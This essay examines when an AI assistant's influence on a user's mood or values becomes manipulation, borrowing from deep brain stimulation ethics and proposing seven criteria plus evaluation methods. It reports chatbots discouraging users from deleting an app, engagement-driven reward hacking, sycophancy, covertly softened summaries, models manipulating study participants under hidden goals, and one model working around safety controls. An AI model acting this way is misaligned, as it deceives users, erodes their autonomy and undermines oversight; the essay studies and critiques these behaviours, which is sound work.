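L. A. Paul argues that some experiences are transformative: they teach people something they could not have known otherwise and change what they care about. Her best-known example is a person deciding whether to become a vampire. Friends who have become vampires say they love it, but the change may have shaped their judgement. The person cannot know beforehand what it would be like, and her present preferences may not survive the choice. Paul suggests that she can still choose rationally by considering whether she wants to discover who she would become.

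Some patients considering deep brain stimulation (DBS) face a similar choice, though most hope to recover something familiar. Paul's argument weakens the authority of their judgement before treatment, because a person who has been depressed since childhood may not know what she would miss by refusing it. The argument is less helpful for AI assistants, because few people who use one to plan a holiday think they are choosing to become someone else, whereas a patient can knowingly choose to find out what life with an implant is like.

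Richard Pettigrew proposes that people take account of the values of their past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. Suppose a patient is deciding whether to raise her voltage permanently. If she leaves it alone, her values will stay the same and she will continue to rate her life 6. At present she would rate life at the higher setting only 3, but once there she would rate it 10. If *w* is the weight on her present values, the higher setting scores

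$$3w + 10(1 - w) = 10 - 7w$$

This is more than 6 whenever *w* is below about 0.57, so with equal weights she should raise the voltage.

The calculation makes the disagreement precise, but its result depends on the weights. It also assumes that a 10 at the higher setting means as much as a 10 would now, but the stimulation may have made her rate more generously. And if an outside system can shape her later self, counting that self's judgement rewards the system for making her enthusiastic. This is less of a worry when the patient's doctor gains nothing from the outcome than when a company profits from her enthusiasm.

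### Conflicting decisions on and off stimulation

Clinicians can often reverse the mental effects of deep brain stimulation within hours. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-discrepancies in medical decision-making*, propose using this whenever a patient with a stimulator has to make a medical decision. If she lacks the capacity to decide, her clinicians should try switching the device on or off to see whether she regains it. If she has capacity, they should offer to ask her twice, once with the stimulation on and once with it off.

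The second check matters because ordinary tests of capacity can miss the problem. In England and Wales, a patient has legal capacity if they can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision. Meier and D'Sa imagine Ruth, who has Parkinson's and bowel cancer, and who passes this test whether her stimulator is on or off. The stimulator lowers her mood, and with it on she chooses a simple operation that will make her more comfortable but leave the cancer. She is more confident with it off, and chooses a harder operation that might remove the cancer.

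Meier and D'Sa compare five ways to handle such a conflict.

| What the clinicians do | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the decision made in her usual device state | It reflects the preferences she has most of the time | Her usual settings may change later |
| Follow her latest decision | She has had the most time and information | She may have spent little time in that state |
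| Follow her earliest decision | It often matches her usual state | She has had the least time and information |
| Show her the reasons she gave in the other state, then ask again | It probably gives the fullest picture | It takes a lot of time and may not end the conflict |
| Redesign the options until she chooses the same one in both states | It removes the conflict | It may leave her with little real choice |

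They do not decide which of Ruth's judgements should count, because that would require a particular theory of authenticity. Confronting her with her earlier reasons seems the best first step, since it gives her something to weigh. But she will always read those reasons with the stimulator either on or off, so she cannot judge them from a neutral state. The proposal is also less suitable for people who have DBS for a psychiatric disorder, because switching it off could cause severe distress or put them in danger. A patient with capacity may refuse the check.

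Patients can also leave instructions in advance. In an advance directive, a patient tells doctors what to do if she later loses capacity. In a Ulysses contract, she asks them to hold her to her decision even if she later objects. Such instructions suit someone like Leentjens's patient, who knew he would become incompetent. They are less useful for someone whose values change while her reasoning remains sound, because, as Meier and D'Sa point out, under current law an earlier decision cannot bind a patient who still has capacity.

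The law has a good reason for this. Letting earlier decisions always prevail would protect people from manipulation, but only by also preventing them from learning and outgrowing those decisions. Scrooge would have told the ghosts to leave, and a man with no interest in music could have forbidden his assistant ever to suggest the piano. A severely depressed woman might have instructed her doctors to ignore any later wish to live differently.

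A weaker kind of instruction can avoid some of this. The woman who wants to stop chatting at eleven could tell her assistant to end the conversation then, and to accept a change to the rule only the next morning. She could still change the rule, but not when the assistant's influence is strongest. This is easy for a bedtime but much harder for a slow change in her values, because she would still have the new values the next morning.

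Deep brain stimulation can be switched off, but Meier and D'Sa note that patients remember what happened in the other state, so switching never fully restores the earlier person. An assistant's past influence cannot be switched off, though the assistant could easily record a user's explanation in January of why she wants something and show it to her in June. She might find it foolish, perhaps rightly, but she would at least have a view to argue with that the intervening months had not shaped.

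## Criteria for telling assistance from manipulation

A record of what a user wanted in January gives her something to compare herself with in June, but it does not settle whether her assistant helped or manipulated her in between. Researchers still disagree about where the line runs, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, but the work on deep brain stimulation (DBS), on theories of manipulation and on AI training suggests seven conditions that an assistant should meet when it affects how a user feels or what she wants:

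1. The user chose the target or knowingly accepted it.
2. She can find out that the system is influencing her, and how.
3. The influence answers to her reasons, or she specifically consented to a route that does not.
4. If the influence would change her evaluative standpoint, she consented to that separately.
5. She can stop the influence and undo its effects.
6. The system does not gain from changes she would reject.
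7. She remains able to judge and cope without the system.

The list combines conditions from several sources. None of the sources includes all seven, and some of their authors would object to parts of the list.

### Where the criteria come from

The requirement that the user choose or accept the target comes from medical consent, but a patient's consent to an adaptive implant does not cover everything the implant may learn to do. The target also has to be specific enough for someone to accept, and "well-being" probably isn't. *Be Happy*, an article on governments that make happiness a policy goal, notes that well-being as a mental state differs markedly from well-being as what people are able to do and be. A user who lets an assistant improve her well-being could have either in mind.

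The need for openness comes from theories that define manipulation as hidden influence. A user should be able to find out what an assistant is doing, but the assistant need not announce every effect as it happens. If it uses short sentences to slow a panicking person's breathing, telling her so at the time would probably not help. Ashton and Franklin (2022) suggest in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that a recommender could show users what it has concluded about their tastes. A user could then correct the recommender if, for example, it had wrongly inferred from her viewing history that she loves 1970s musicals. An assistant could likewise show a user that it has begun answering her more warmly because she stays calmer when it does.

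The condition about reasons assumes that a person's own reasons should guide any influence on her, either directly or through her consent. *Neuroethics Symposium on Focquaert & Schermer* summarises a related distinction that Focquaert and Schermer draw, based on how actively a person takes part. Cognitive behavioural therapy works only if the patient makes an effort over time, whereas deep brain stimulation requires very little of her.

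*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* argues that changing someone's moral emotions by a technique that bypasses reasoning undermines her self-determination even if she consented, because it makes her a passive recipient. This seems too strict as a general rule, since it would count against a depressed patient's informed choice of deep brain stimulation. But the argument is more persuasive for moral emotions than for low mood, because people rely partly on their moral emotions to judge what happens to them.

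An influence that would alter the user's values should require separate consent. As Pugh argues of deep brain stimulation patients, people need their values to judge the influence itself, so agreeing to feel better doesn't cover a change in what they count as better. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with language models can disempower people, raises the same concern. It defines a distortion of value judgement as a change that does not reflect the user's authentic values, and includes cases where the user uncritically adopts the AI's confident moral verdicts.

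A user can sometimes give separate consent without filling out a form. If a man tells his friend that she is too ambitious and explains why, she can weigh his reasons and decide whether to become less ambitious. An assistant can seek consent the same way if it makes clear what it is arguing for. It needs explicit permission when it influences the user by means other than open argument, or through many small steps whose direction the user can't see.

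The requirement also should not prevent people from changing their values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that people sometimes do this on purpose, for example by practising an art form to appreciate it better. Small changes may not need permission. According to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, several authors have argued convincingly that drastic changes of identity typically call for stopping a treatment, while mild or moderate ones are not necessarily a problem.

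Being able to stop and reverse an influence is one of the main safeguards of deep brain stimulation (DBS), but an off switch is useful only to someone who knows when to use it. Tesink and colleagues observe that a patient may be physically able to turn off her implant without knowing what action it has just selected. AI assistants may also make leaving harder. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, connect this with corrigibility, the AI safety principle that people should be able to modify or shut down a system without it resisting. They report that Replika's companion chatbots have tried to dissuade users from deleting the app. Attachment can have a similar effect even when the chatbot makes no such attempt, and some users have grieved when a companion service closed.

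The condition about gain comes from the mathematics of preference shifts, in which training reinforces whatever raises the reward. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues define "social reward hacking" as an AI system using social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions for short-term rewards, such as longer conversations, at the expense of her psychological well-being. The condition here is broader, because a user may reject a change even if it does her no psychological harm. A system can also gain when nobody is paying for engagement. For example, Ashton and Franklin point out that a recommender can predict its users better by making them more predictable.

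The concern for independence comes from relational theories of autonomy and from research on assistive machines. Andriella and colleagues distinguish support, which helps a person act, from substitution, which replaces the person's judgement or action. Too much help from a robot may leave people less skilled and less confident. The researchers cite an older person in a care home who refused to sleep without Paro, a robot pet. They argue that users need help to rebuild their independence when a robot is withdrawn.

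### Which failures are decisive

An assistant that fails one of these conditions has not necessarily manipulated the user, but three failures each seem serious enough to count as manipulation on their own. The first is misleading the user about the assistant's influence, for instance by denying that it tailors its replies to keep her talking. The second is changing something that matters to her in a way that bypasses her reasoning and lacks her consent. The third is changing her values in this way, even if she earlier agreed to let the assistant improve her mood. In each case she has lost some control over her own mind because she had no fair chance to consider the influence or refuse it.

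The criterion must be limited to effects on things that matter to the user, because almost every conversation has some effect that nobody chose. A cheerful greeting may lift a user's mood for a minute without giving her any reason to be cheerful. That isn't manipulation, but a thousand greetings that gradually made her reluctant to talk to anyone else would be different.

Other failures are matters of degree. An assistant that urges a user to see a dentist when she only asked for a recipe has chosen its own goal, but if it openly gives her good reasons, it is presumptuous rather than manipulative. Users cannot undo some effects, since nobody can unlearn a fact at will. Relying on a navigation app may make a driver worse at finding his way, and he may reasonably accept that tradeoff.

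A system that would gain from unwelcome changes may never cause any, so failing this criterion is a warning rather than proof of manipulation. Still, it makes the user's approval weaker evidence that the assistant has served her well, and it gives outsiders a reason to look harder for the other failures.

An assistant that meets six conditions and lies to its user about the seventh is still manipulating her, so nobody should add up passes and failures to get a score. But strength in one respect can sometimes make up for weakness in another. The harder an effect is to reverse, the clearer the consent should be beforehand, so vague consent is more tolerable when the effect wears off within the hour. A man with dementia may sensibly accept lifelong dependence on an assistant that reminds him to take his medicine, because the alternative is to depend on someone else or go without.

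The criteria can also conflict with duties unrelated to manipulation. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026), a training programme for engineers and reviewers, includes an exercise in which a user tells a chatbot that they are panicking but asks for privacy. Trainees discuss whether the chatbot should alert somebody and, if so, whether it should tell the user. The seven conditions don't settle whether to send the alert, which depends on how great the danger is. But they give a strong reason to tell the user, since a secret alert would mislead the user about what kind of conversation they are having.

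### Four ways to keep someone calm

A woman's employer is cutting jobs, and her teenage son has stopped going to school. She asks her AI assistant, which also summarises her email, to help her stay calm in the evenings. Here are four ways it might do so.

The first version teaches her a breathing exercise and shows her how to write down each worry with the next thing she can do about it. The second softens bad news in her email without telling her. The third learns which phrases keep her talking, because the company rewards long conversations and she is calm while they last. The fourth gradually changes what she cares about, until her job and her son's schooling no longer worry her.

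| Condition | Teaches a technique | Softens bad news | Keeps her talking | Changes what she cares about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She chose the target | Yes | Partly: she wanted calm, not ignorance | No: the real target is long conversations | Partly: she wanted calm, but with her values intact |
| She can find out | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reasons or specific consent | Yes | No | No | No |
| Separate consent to changed values | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed unless her values shift | No |
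| She can stop and undo it | Yes | Not until she notices | With difficulty | She can stop, but perhaps not undo it |
| No gain from unwelcome changes | Depends on the company | Depends on how it is trained | No | Depends on how it is trained |
| She can judge and cope alone | Better than before | Worse | Probably worse | Worse at judging, though she may cope |

An AI system can teach an anxious user a technique such as slow breathing. Slow breathing gives her no reason to be calm, but she knows what it is for and decides each time whether to do it. Writing down her worries may also help her see which of them she can act on. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* makes a similar distinction about moral improvement, and favours technology that helps people recognise and respond to reasons over technology that produces better motives directly.

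Psychologists call interventions of this kind "boosts". *Citizens Versus the Internet* says that boosts aim to build lasting skills, and argues that they have to be transparent because they need the person's active cooperation. People may not actually acquire the skill, however. *A randomized field experiment comparing nudges and boosts for household electricity conservation* (Paunov, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, 2026) tested the two approaches over 24 weeks in 140 student homes in Stockholm. One group received practical tips for saving electricity, another saw how its consumption compared with other people's, and a third received neither.

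Relative to the third group, the tips cut consumption by about 1.9 kilowatt-hours a week and the comparisons by about 2.0. The researchers had expected the tips to work better, and their advantage to grow as people learned. But participants' knowledge improved only slightly, and by the end they were looking at less than one tip a week. Saving electricity is very different from coping with fear, but the result is a reason to check whether the woman can calm herself without the assistant, rather than assume she can because it gave her lessons.

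Even in this version, a company that loses money when she no longer needs help has a reason to teach her slowly, or to teach exercises that work only inside the app.

**Softening bad news.** Suppose a user's employer writes that her department may close, and that anyone who wants a transfer must apply by Friday. The assistant's summary mentions only that the company is discussing some changes. She doesn't worry, and she misses the deadline. The assistant has manipulated her even if nobody profited and it was trying, in whatever sense a program can, to do what she asked.

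Gentle wording is fine as long as it preserves the facts. A user could also ask the assistant in advance to hold back work email until morning unless she has to act on it that night. She would know no more about the news that evening than if the assistant had withheld it without asking, but she would have chosen this and would know that email might be waiting.

The version that keeps her talking need not tell her anything false. It might learn that she stays another 20 minutes if it mentions her son just as she is about to leave. She would probably rate it highly because the conversations calm her, even though she now sleeps less.

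A remark about a user's son could be exactly what she needs, so whether it is manipulative depends partly on when the assistant makes it. If the assistant mentions him whenever that will keep her online, even on nights when she has said she is exhausted, it is responding to her habits and not to her reasons. An assistant that served her reasons would sometimes let her end the conversation.

An assistant can also meet a user's goal by changing what she cares about. For example, a mother whose son has stopped going to school might want help feeling calmer. Over several months, the assistant responds warmly whenever she says that school doesn't suit everyone, and briefly when she wonders how to help him go back. She becomes calm because she no longer minds much whether he goes. The assistant has met her goal, but she never agreed to this way of reaching it, just as Patient X never agreed to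 have her implant prevent a depressive episode by making her euphoric. The mother can't easily see the problem, because she now judges the result by her new values.

The same influence, if open, might be the most helpful of the four. The assistant could ask whether she expects too much of herself at work, explain what she would gain and lose by wanting less, and leave her to think about it. If she decides a few weeks later to stop chasing promotion, she has changed what she cares about and knows why.

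The criteria protect only the user. Even if she had knowingly agreed to care less about her son's education, he would still have a complaint.

### Where the comparison with DBS breaks down

Several of these conditions come from the treatment of patients with implants. Some differences between those patients and an assistant's users call for a stricter standard than in medicine, and others call for a looser one.

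An assistant usually has no diagnosis to work from, so the user has to set the target. The standard is therefore stricter than in medicine about who sets the target, but looser about what it can be. A doctor can refuse to make a healthy patient happier because that isn't medicine, but a healthy user can still ask an assistant for a joke.

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* against treating vulnerability as a fixed label, which is a reason not to have an assistant guess which users are fragile. Someone may become vulnerable after a divorce or a lost job, and a label can become an excuse for overriding what she says she needs. They prefer to look at the situation, including what the user is talking about and how the relationship with the system is developing. They make a partial exception for children, because an assistant may shape what a child expects of relationships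 without any sign of it in the conversation.

Chatbot users also have no clinician to notice changes they miss themselves. The families of hypomanic patients could call the hospital, but a husband worried about his wife's chatbot has nobody to call. The standard is therefore stricter, especially about openness and the ability to stop. The company has to build in some of the monitoring a clinic would do, without reporting every bad mood to a stranger.

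Patients agree to deep brain stimulation before an operation, whereas people gradually start using an assistant for more and more things. Asking permission before every kind word would be intolerable, so the standard for consent has to be looser for small effects. It should be stricter for large ones, because clicking to accept terms of service is a much weaker form of consent than agreeing to an operation after talking with a surgeon. Ashton and Franklin offer film classification as a model. A rating warns people early enough to avoid a film, even though it doesn't predict how the film will affect a particular viewer. An assistant could similarly ask for consent when it first starts trying to affect a user's mood, and again if it changes its target or method.

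Implant manufacturers also make money, but they do not normally earn more each time a device stimulates the brain. An assistant's operator may earn more from every extra hour of conversation. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive asking how anyone could fail to fall in love with something that is always there and never criticises. The condition about gain should therefore be stricter for assistants than it usually needs to be for implants.

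The standard is looser for an assistant that talks to a user than for an implant, because the assistant can give reasons and the user can reject them. The assistant needs no special permission to argue with her. But this applies only to influence that works through reasons. By Levy's parity argument, a soothing tone that changes someone the way an electrical pulse would is held to the same standard as the pulse. An assistant that could explain what it is doing but doesn't also has less excuse than an implant's makers, because an electrode can't explain itself.

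Closing the app doesn't undo the changes an assistant has made to a user's mental states. Because these effects are harder to reverse than those of a stimulator, the standard should be stricter about consent beforehand, and an assistant should try small changes before large ones.

### Friends, therapists and advertisers

Ordinary people often fail these conditions without being manipulative. A man who tells a funny story after a funeral has not asked whether anyone wants cheering up, and it would be odd if he had. But his influence is small, everyone can see what he is doing, and he gains nothing that they would resent. He falls short only in ways that are a matter of degree. People already call friends manipulative when they fail badly, by using guilt or secrets to keep someone close.

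Friends also have limits that assistants lack. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues quote a blogger who became attached to a chatbot and noticed that it never got tired or took longer to reply. They cite studies in which people were more inclined to take advice from someone they felt close to. A companion app can have that advantage with millions of people at once, and its maker can keep whichever phrases work best. The same standard should apply to a person who could do this.

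Good therapists mostly meet these criteria. They agree on goals with the patient, can explain their methods when asked, and usually expect treatment to end. They can't undo an insight, but the patient came to therapy for insight. A therapist who kept patients dependent to keep collecting fees would fail the criteria, and few colleagues would defend the practice.

Many advertisers fail these criteria, which seems right. People object to showing a diet advertisement to a girl when she feels insecure for much the same reasons as those listed. A soup commercial with cheerful music is different, because it has little effect on anything important and viewers know it is trying to sell them soup. An assistant's user has more reason than those viewers to lower her guard, because she thinks the assistant is working for her.

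### Paternalism

Some users want flattery, or would rather have an assistant write their letters than learn to write better ones. Forbidding this would be paternalistic. Most of the conditions allow it, because they restrict only what a system may do to people without their agreement. For example, a woman can have an assistant that praises all her poems if she asks for one and knows that it will.

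The condition about independence is harder to defend. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues mention "friction by design", which means putting small obstacles in the way of AI help so that people keep their abilities. A student might want that before an exam. But an assistant that secretly made itself less useful so that a 50-year-old accountant would practise mental arithmetic would be choosing the goal itself and hiding its method. It would violate other conditions on the list to satisfy this last one. Users should therefore be able to waive this protection for a particular skill.

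The case for protecting a user's ability to judge the assistant itself is stronger, because a user who gives that up can't tell whether her other choices still serve her or when to reverse them. Even so, a company can do a lot to protect this ability without overruling her, by making it easy to see what has changed and to get a second opinion elsewhere.

Treating everyone as fragile also has drawbacks. Xu and colleagues argue that removing warm language from all replies would take support away from isolated people, some of whom would move to less regulated systems. They add that a colder system is not necessarily safer, because withholding recognition can hurt someone who is distressed partly because others don't believe them. Shen and colleagues note that steering a user away from a considered personal choice may benefit society and still be paternalistic. The seven conditions favour the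 user in such cases, so anyone who wants an assistant to serve the public good by covert steering will find them too strict.

### Consent that the system has shaped

The most difficult objection is that an assistant could produce the consent it needs. Ashton and Franklin admit that their own proposal has this problem. They want recommenders to respect meta-preferences, which are what people want to want, such as wishing they enjoyed exercise. But a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first and then change the user's preferences with their apparent consent. Ashton and Franklin think this would be harder than changing preferences directly, but they say nobody knows how hard.

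An assistant might manipulate a user without planning to. Suppose it praises her whenever she describes herself as open to change. Three months later, it asks whether she wants help becoming less attached to her family, and she says yes. The praise may have influenced her answer, but the answer is sincere, and a record of her consent would show no problem.

Consent given before the influence began is better evidence than consent given afterwards, but new questions will come up once it has begun. Whoever benefits from a yes should not control when or how they are asked. An assistant could otherwise ask a user on an evening when she has just quarrelled with her sister. A fixed date, neutral wording and a week to reply would make that harder, as would having someone with nothing to gain from her answer ask the question. A refusal should also count for more than an agreement, because the assistant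 has been pushing her towards agreeing.

No consent is free of all influence. A developer could try to correct for this by asking what a user would want with full information and time to think, but *Recognising the importance of preference change* points out that this standard also depends on meta-preferences, since some people feel that their true preferences emerge in more emotional moments. If a user agrees to care less about her family and the system gains from it, even sincere agreement deserves some suspicion. Developers can remove that gain, so that training has no particular tendency to make her agree.

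## How to test an AI assistant against the criteria

If a company says that its assistant gains nothing from changing its users, outsiders will want evidence. Evaluators can check some of the seven conditions by reading the assistant's replies, but to check others, such as whether users can still cope without it, they have to follow people for months. AI developers mostly test replies. Researchers who study deep brain stimulation (DBS) have more experience following people, and several of their methods transfer well to testing assistants.

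### Scripted tests

The easiest method is to send a model prepared messages and judge its replies. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts to draw out six kinds of behaviour and sent them to 14 models. Three of those models then judged all the replies. One of the six behaviours, "sneaking", means changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it, for example by softening bad news in an email. The judges found sneaking in 79% of the relevant replies, attempts to build a sense of friendship in 77%, and sycophancy in 13%. The average across all six behaviours was 48%, with individual models ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

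These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The scores also don't estimate how the models ordinarily behave, because the prompts were designed to provoke the behaviour being tested. The average includes how readily a model writes harmful material, such as misinformation, which need not involve manipulating the user. But scripted tests are quick and repeatable, so a developer can run them on every new version.

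Since the GPT-4o update, OpenAI has added more tests of this kind. One test set uses a language model to judge whether replies break OpenAI's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update reduced undesirable replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. This figure measures only the model's replies, so users may not have become less dependent. Progress is also hard to track across reports because OpenAI changes its test sets and judges over time, and it warns that older scores are generally not comparable.

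Models used as judges may also miss the harms that matter most here. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) tested how well six models detect manipulation and found them weak at recognising harm to autonomy and risks that develop over time.

A model can also do well on one test by getting worse in another way. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies (excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones). A flattery test that asks for feedback on novels should therefore include good novels as well as bad ones.

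### Simulated users

Prepared messages don't change in response to what the model writes, so developers also have language models play the people it talks to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test in which the model runs an influence campaign on simulated social media, either to discourage people from voting or to inflame divisions between groups. The normal version refused, so Anthropic tested a version with less training against harmful requests. That version's median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 23.5 and 26.0 for Claude Opus 5.

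Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive. The scores were so close to the maximum that the test could not distinguish between strong models, and Claude simulated the targets. Only tests with human participants can show whether someone comes to trust the model or still holds a new belief after the conversation. The test also measures what a model can do to strangers on a client's orders, rather than what an assistant does to its own user.

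Simulation is more useful for checking whether an assistant responds to a user's reasons. An evaluator can copy a conversation, change one fact and see whether the advice changes. For example, the woman who asks whether to cancel her subscription could use the service daily in one copy and not have opened it since spring in the other. If the assistant argues equally hard for staying in both, her reasons probably aren't guiding its advice.

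### Experiments on manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments in which Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and rated their views from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about it. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The others talked for at least five turns with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics with half of this group and not to deceive the other half.

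In the policy conversations, a language model acting as judge checked replies for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model being tested was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when that model had only the hidden goal, so the goal alone was enough to produce some manipulation. But the extra tactics used when it was told to manipulate often made no difference to how many people changed their minds or acted on their views, for instance by giving up part of a bonus.

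Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in belief, while disparaging other groups was correlated with more. A participant who resists may prompt the model to try more guilt, so the correlation doesn't show that guilt backfires. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested. Still, the results fit those of Shen and colleagues, whose manipulation detectors did not predict how far beliefs moved. Evaluators should count manipulative tactics and measure their effects separately.

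The results also varied by subject and country. Compared with the cards, the model was most effective on investments and least effective on health. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A reassuring test of an assistant with British investors would therefore be weak evidence of how it affects lonely teenagers in India.

Google DeepMind (2026) uses these experiments as a basis for testing its models. The experiments are good evidence of what Gemini can do when somebody gives it a hidden goal. They can't show whether training on approval would give an assistant such a goal, because every version that participants talked to already had one. Each participant also had only one conversation, and Akbulut and colleagues leave companionship and mental health to later work.

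Running these experiments on simulated people would be much cheaper, but the results would be less reliable. The Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real ones. Shen and colleagues asked language models to predict how much each person's belief would change. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes was only about 0.3 to 0.5, and some models consistently overestimated or underestimated the change.

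### Audits of real conversations

Companies can also monitor real conversations, which are less artificial than tests and numerous enough to reveal rare behaviour. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked. A test of 660 ordinary prompts would have at most about a 6% chance of catching behaviour that rare. A company could use similar monitoring to find cases where an assistant makes users feel guilty for leaving or falsely denies trying to keep them talking, though Anthropic was not looking for manipulation of users.

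A conversation log doesn't show what the user wanted before she opened the app or what she did after closing it. If she tells her assistant that she no longer cares about promotion, the transcript may look the same whether she has outgrown her ambition or the assistant has worn it down. *Who's in Charge?* and the research on delusional spirals examined real conversations. Such studies are useful for finding harms that nobody thought to test for. But to find out whether the assistant caused a change, researchers need a comparison group and a record from before the change began.

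### What transfers from DBS research

Researchers can switch a brain stimulator on or off without telling the patient. *Affective modulation of the associative-limbic subthalamic nucleus* describes testing people with OCD on two successive days, with stimulation on one day and off the other. The patients could not reliably tell which day was which, so their expectations are unlikely to explain any difference between the two.

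Users can tell whether a chatbot is replying, so the nearest equivalent to sham stimulation is a second assistant that differs only in the feature under test. Users need not know which assistant they have. This design follows the advice in *Methodological Considerations for Setting Up Deep Brain Stimulation Studies for New Indications* that groups in a trial should differ only in the treatment they receive.

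Many DBS trials give each patient both real and sham stimulation in random order, so that patients serve as their own comparison. This requires fewer people, but the effects of one period have to wear off before the next. Wang and colleagues allowed two days for this before each two-week period, but two days would not undo months of conversation with an assistant. Switching people between versions of an assistant therefore works for testing quick effects, such as how long they stay after saying goodnight, but testing slow changes in values requires separate groups.

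Taking away something that helps can cause distress. *Best practices for clinical trials of deep brain stimulation for neuropsychiatric indications* (Tremblay-McGaw, Hamlat and colleagues, 2025), which draws on five years of the UCSF depression trial, warns that patients who have felt stimulation work may become anxious when they know a sham period is coming. Some participants came to believe that the team was deliberately withholding a good setting. The paper calls for explicit rules for ending a sham period early if a patient deteriorates.

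Long sham periods also deter people. *Deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant major depressive disorder* describes a trial that began with one week on and one week off, because experience with six-month blinded phases suggested that many patients would refuse or drop out. A trial of an assistant should let people end a break from it early, but record who does and keep them in the results, because excluding them would remove many of the most attached users.

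### Measuring change against what people value

Cynthia Kubu, Joshua Wilt and their colleagues developed a method for tracking what each patient cares about. Wilt and colleagues explain that standard questionnaires cover traits chosen in advance, which may not be the ones that matter most to a patient. Interviews can reveal which ones do, but their results are hard to compare across people. The method combines the two by asking patients what they value and then having them rate it repeatedly.

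Kubu's team first studied patients' goals. *Proceedings of the Seventh Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* describes studies in which patients with Parkinson's recorded their hopes before surgery for deep brain stimulation (DBS), and researchers followed up three and six months afterward. Patients mainly wanted DBS for the sake of larger aims in life, such as their relationships, and not just to get rid of a tremor. The team later applied the method to personality. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* presents a study in which patients describe their personality in an interview and then choose their most important characteristics.

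Merner and colleagues used this method for the traits that patients most feared losing, and based every rating on the patient's original description of the trait. Patients' average ratings were stable between 6 and 12 months after surgery (correlation 0.83), and the changes they reported over time tended to correlate with those their care partners saw (0.30 to 0.66). The changes were unrelated to how much patients' movement had improved, so patients were probably not just rating everything higher because they could walk better. The researchers also asked how much patients had changed overall, which might catch changes that the list of traits missed.

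The method should transfer easily to assistants, since it involves no electrodes and takes only a few minutes. Healthy users may find it harder than patients to say what they fear losing, because nobody has warned them of a risk. An interview beforehand would help. Before surgery, depressed patients told Thomson and colleagues that illness had hidden their outgoing or joking side, which gave the researchers specific traits to ask about afterwards.

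### A trial of two assistants

A developer could combine these methods by comparing two versions of one assistant. It would train one version further on users' thumbs-up ratings and on whether users come back. It would train the other for the same amount on reviewers' judgements of whether each reply served the user's stated goals. The model, memory and design would otherwise be identical. The developer would assign participants to a version at random, and neither they nor their interviewers would know which one they had. Participants would agree to this beforehand, knowing that one version might do more to please them.

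Before the test starts, each participant writes down three goals for the next few months and the three traits she would least like to lose, with an example of each. She rates them from 0 to 100 and says which changes she would welcome. She also does two tasks without AI, such as finding the flaw in a piece of advice and planning a difficult conversation. A friend who sees her often separately rates the same traits.

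She then uses the assistant for three months and goes without it for one month. She can end the break early if she finds it distressing. The researchers ask what she used instead, because some people will open another chatbot.

After the break, an interviewer with no ties to the company meets her away from the app and has her repeat the tasks and rate her goals and traits again, with her original descriptions in front of her but not her original scores. The friend does the same and also says whether anything about her is new, because a list of feared losses would miss new recklessness and she might not notice it herself.

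Next, the interviewer describes how both versions were trained and asks the user how she would feel about her changes if she had used each one. Everyone answers both questions before learning which version they had, since hearing "yours was trained to please you" could provoke an objection. The interviewer then tells the user which version she had and shows her examples from her own conversations. Examples may help more than a general explanation. When Smith and colleagues piloted their warnings about manipulative tactics, one participant had felt pushed but could not say how until labels under the messages identified the chatbot's tactics.

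Each of the seven conditions needs its own measure, and some of the measures come from tests alongside the trial.

| Condition | Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the target | Compare her written goals with what the conversations pursued | Time goes to aims she never mentioned |
| She can find out about the influence | Ask the assistant how it was trained and what it is trying to do, then check the developer's records | It denies or hides an aim |
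| The influence answers to her reasons | Replay conversations with one important fact changed | The advice stays the same |
| Separate consent to changed values | Ratings of valued traits, the friend's report and any record of consent | Her values shift without her permission |
| She can stop and undo it | Distress and early returns during the break, and changes that outlast it | She can't stay away, or an unwanted change remains |
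| No gain from changes she would reject | Compare the reward from users who later reject their changes with the reward from other users | Rejected changes earned more reward |
| She can judge and cope alone | The two tasks, before and after | She does worse than users of the other version |

The most worrying result would be that people preferred the approval-trained version while using it, but afterwards had lost more of what they wanted to keep and objected more often to how they had changed. If they had changed more but were glad of it even after hearing the explanation, the assistant might have helped them grow, or it might have changed the values they judged by. The friends' reports and the tasks would help distinguish these two possibilities, though perhaps not conclusively.

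This trial compares two assistants, so it can't show whether both of them change people. That would require a third group with no assistant.

### How many people it takes

Trials of psychiatric DBS are usually tiny. *The effects of deep-brain non-stimulation in severe obsessive-compulsive disorder* could pool only four double-blind trials, with 49 patients in all. A trial of an assistant can be much larger because it needs no surgery, and the size matters because the assistant's average effects may be small.

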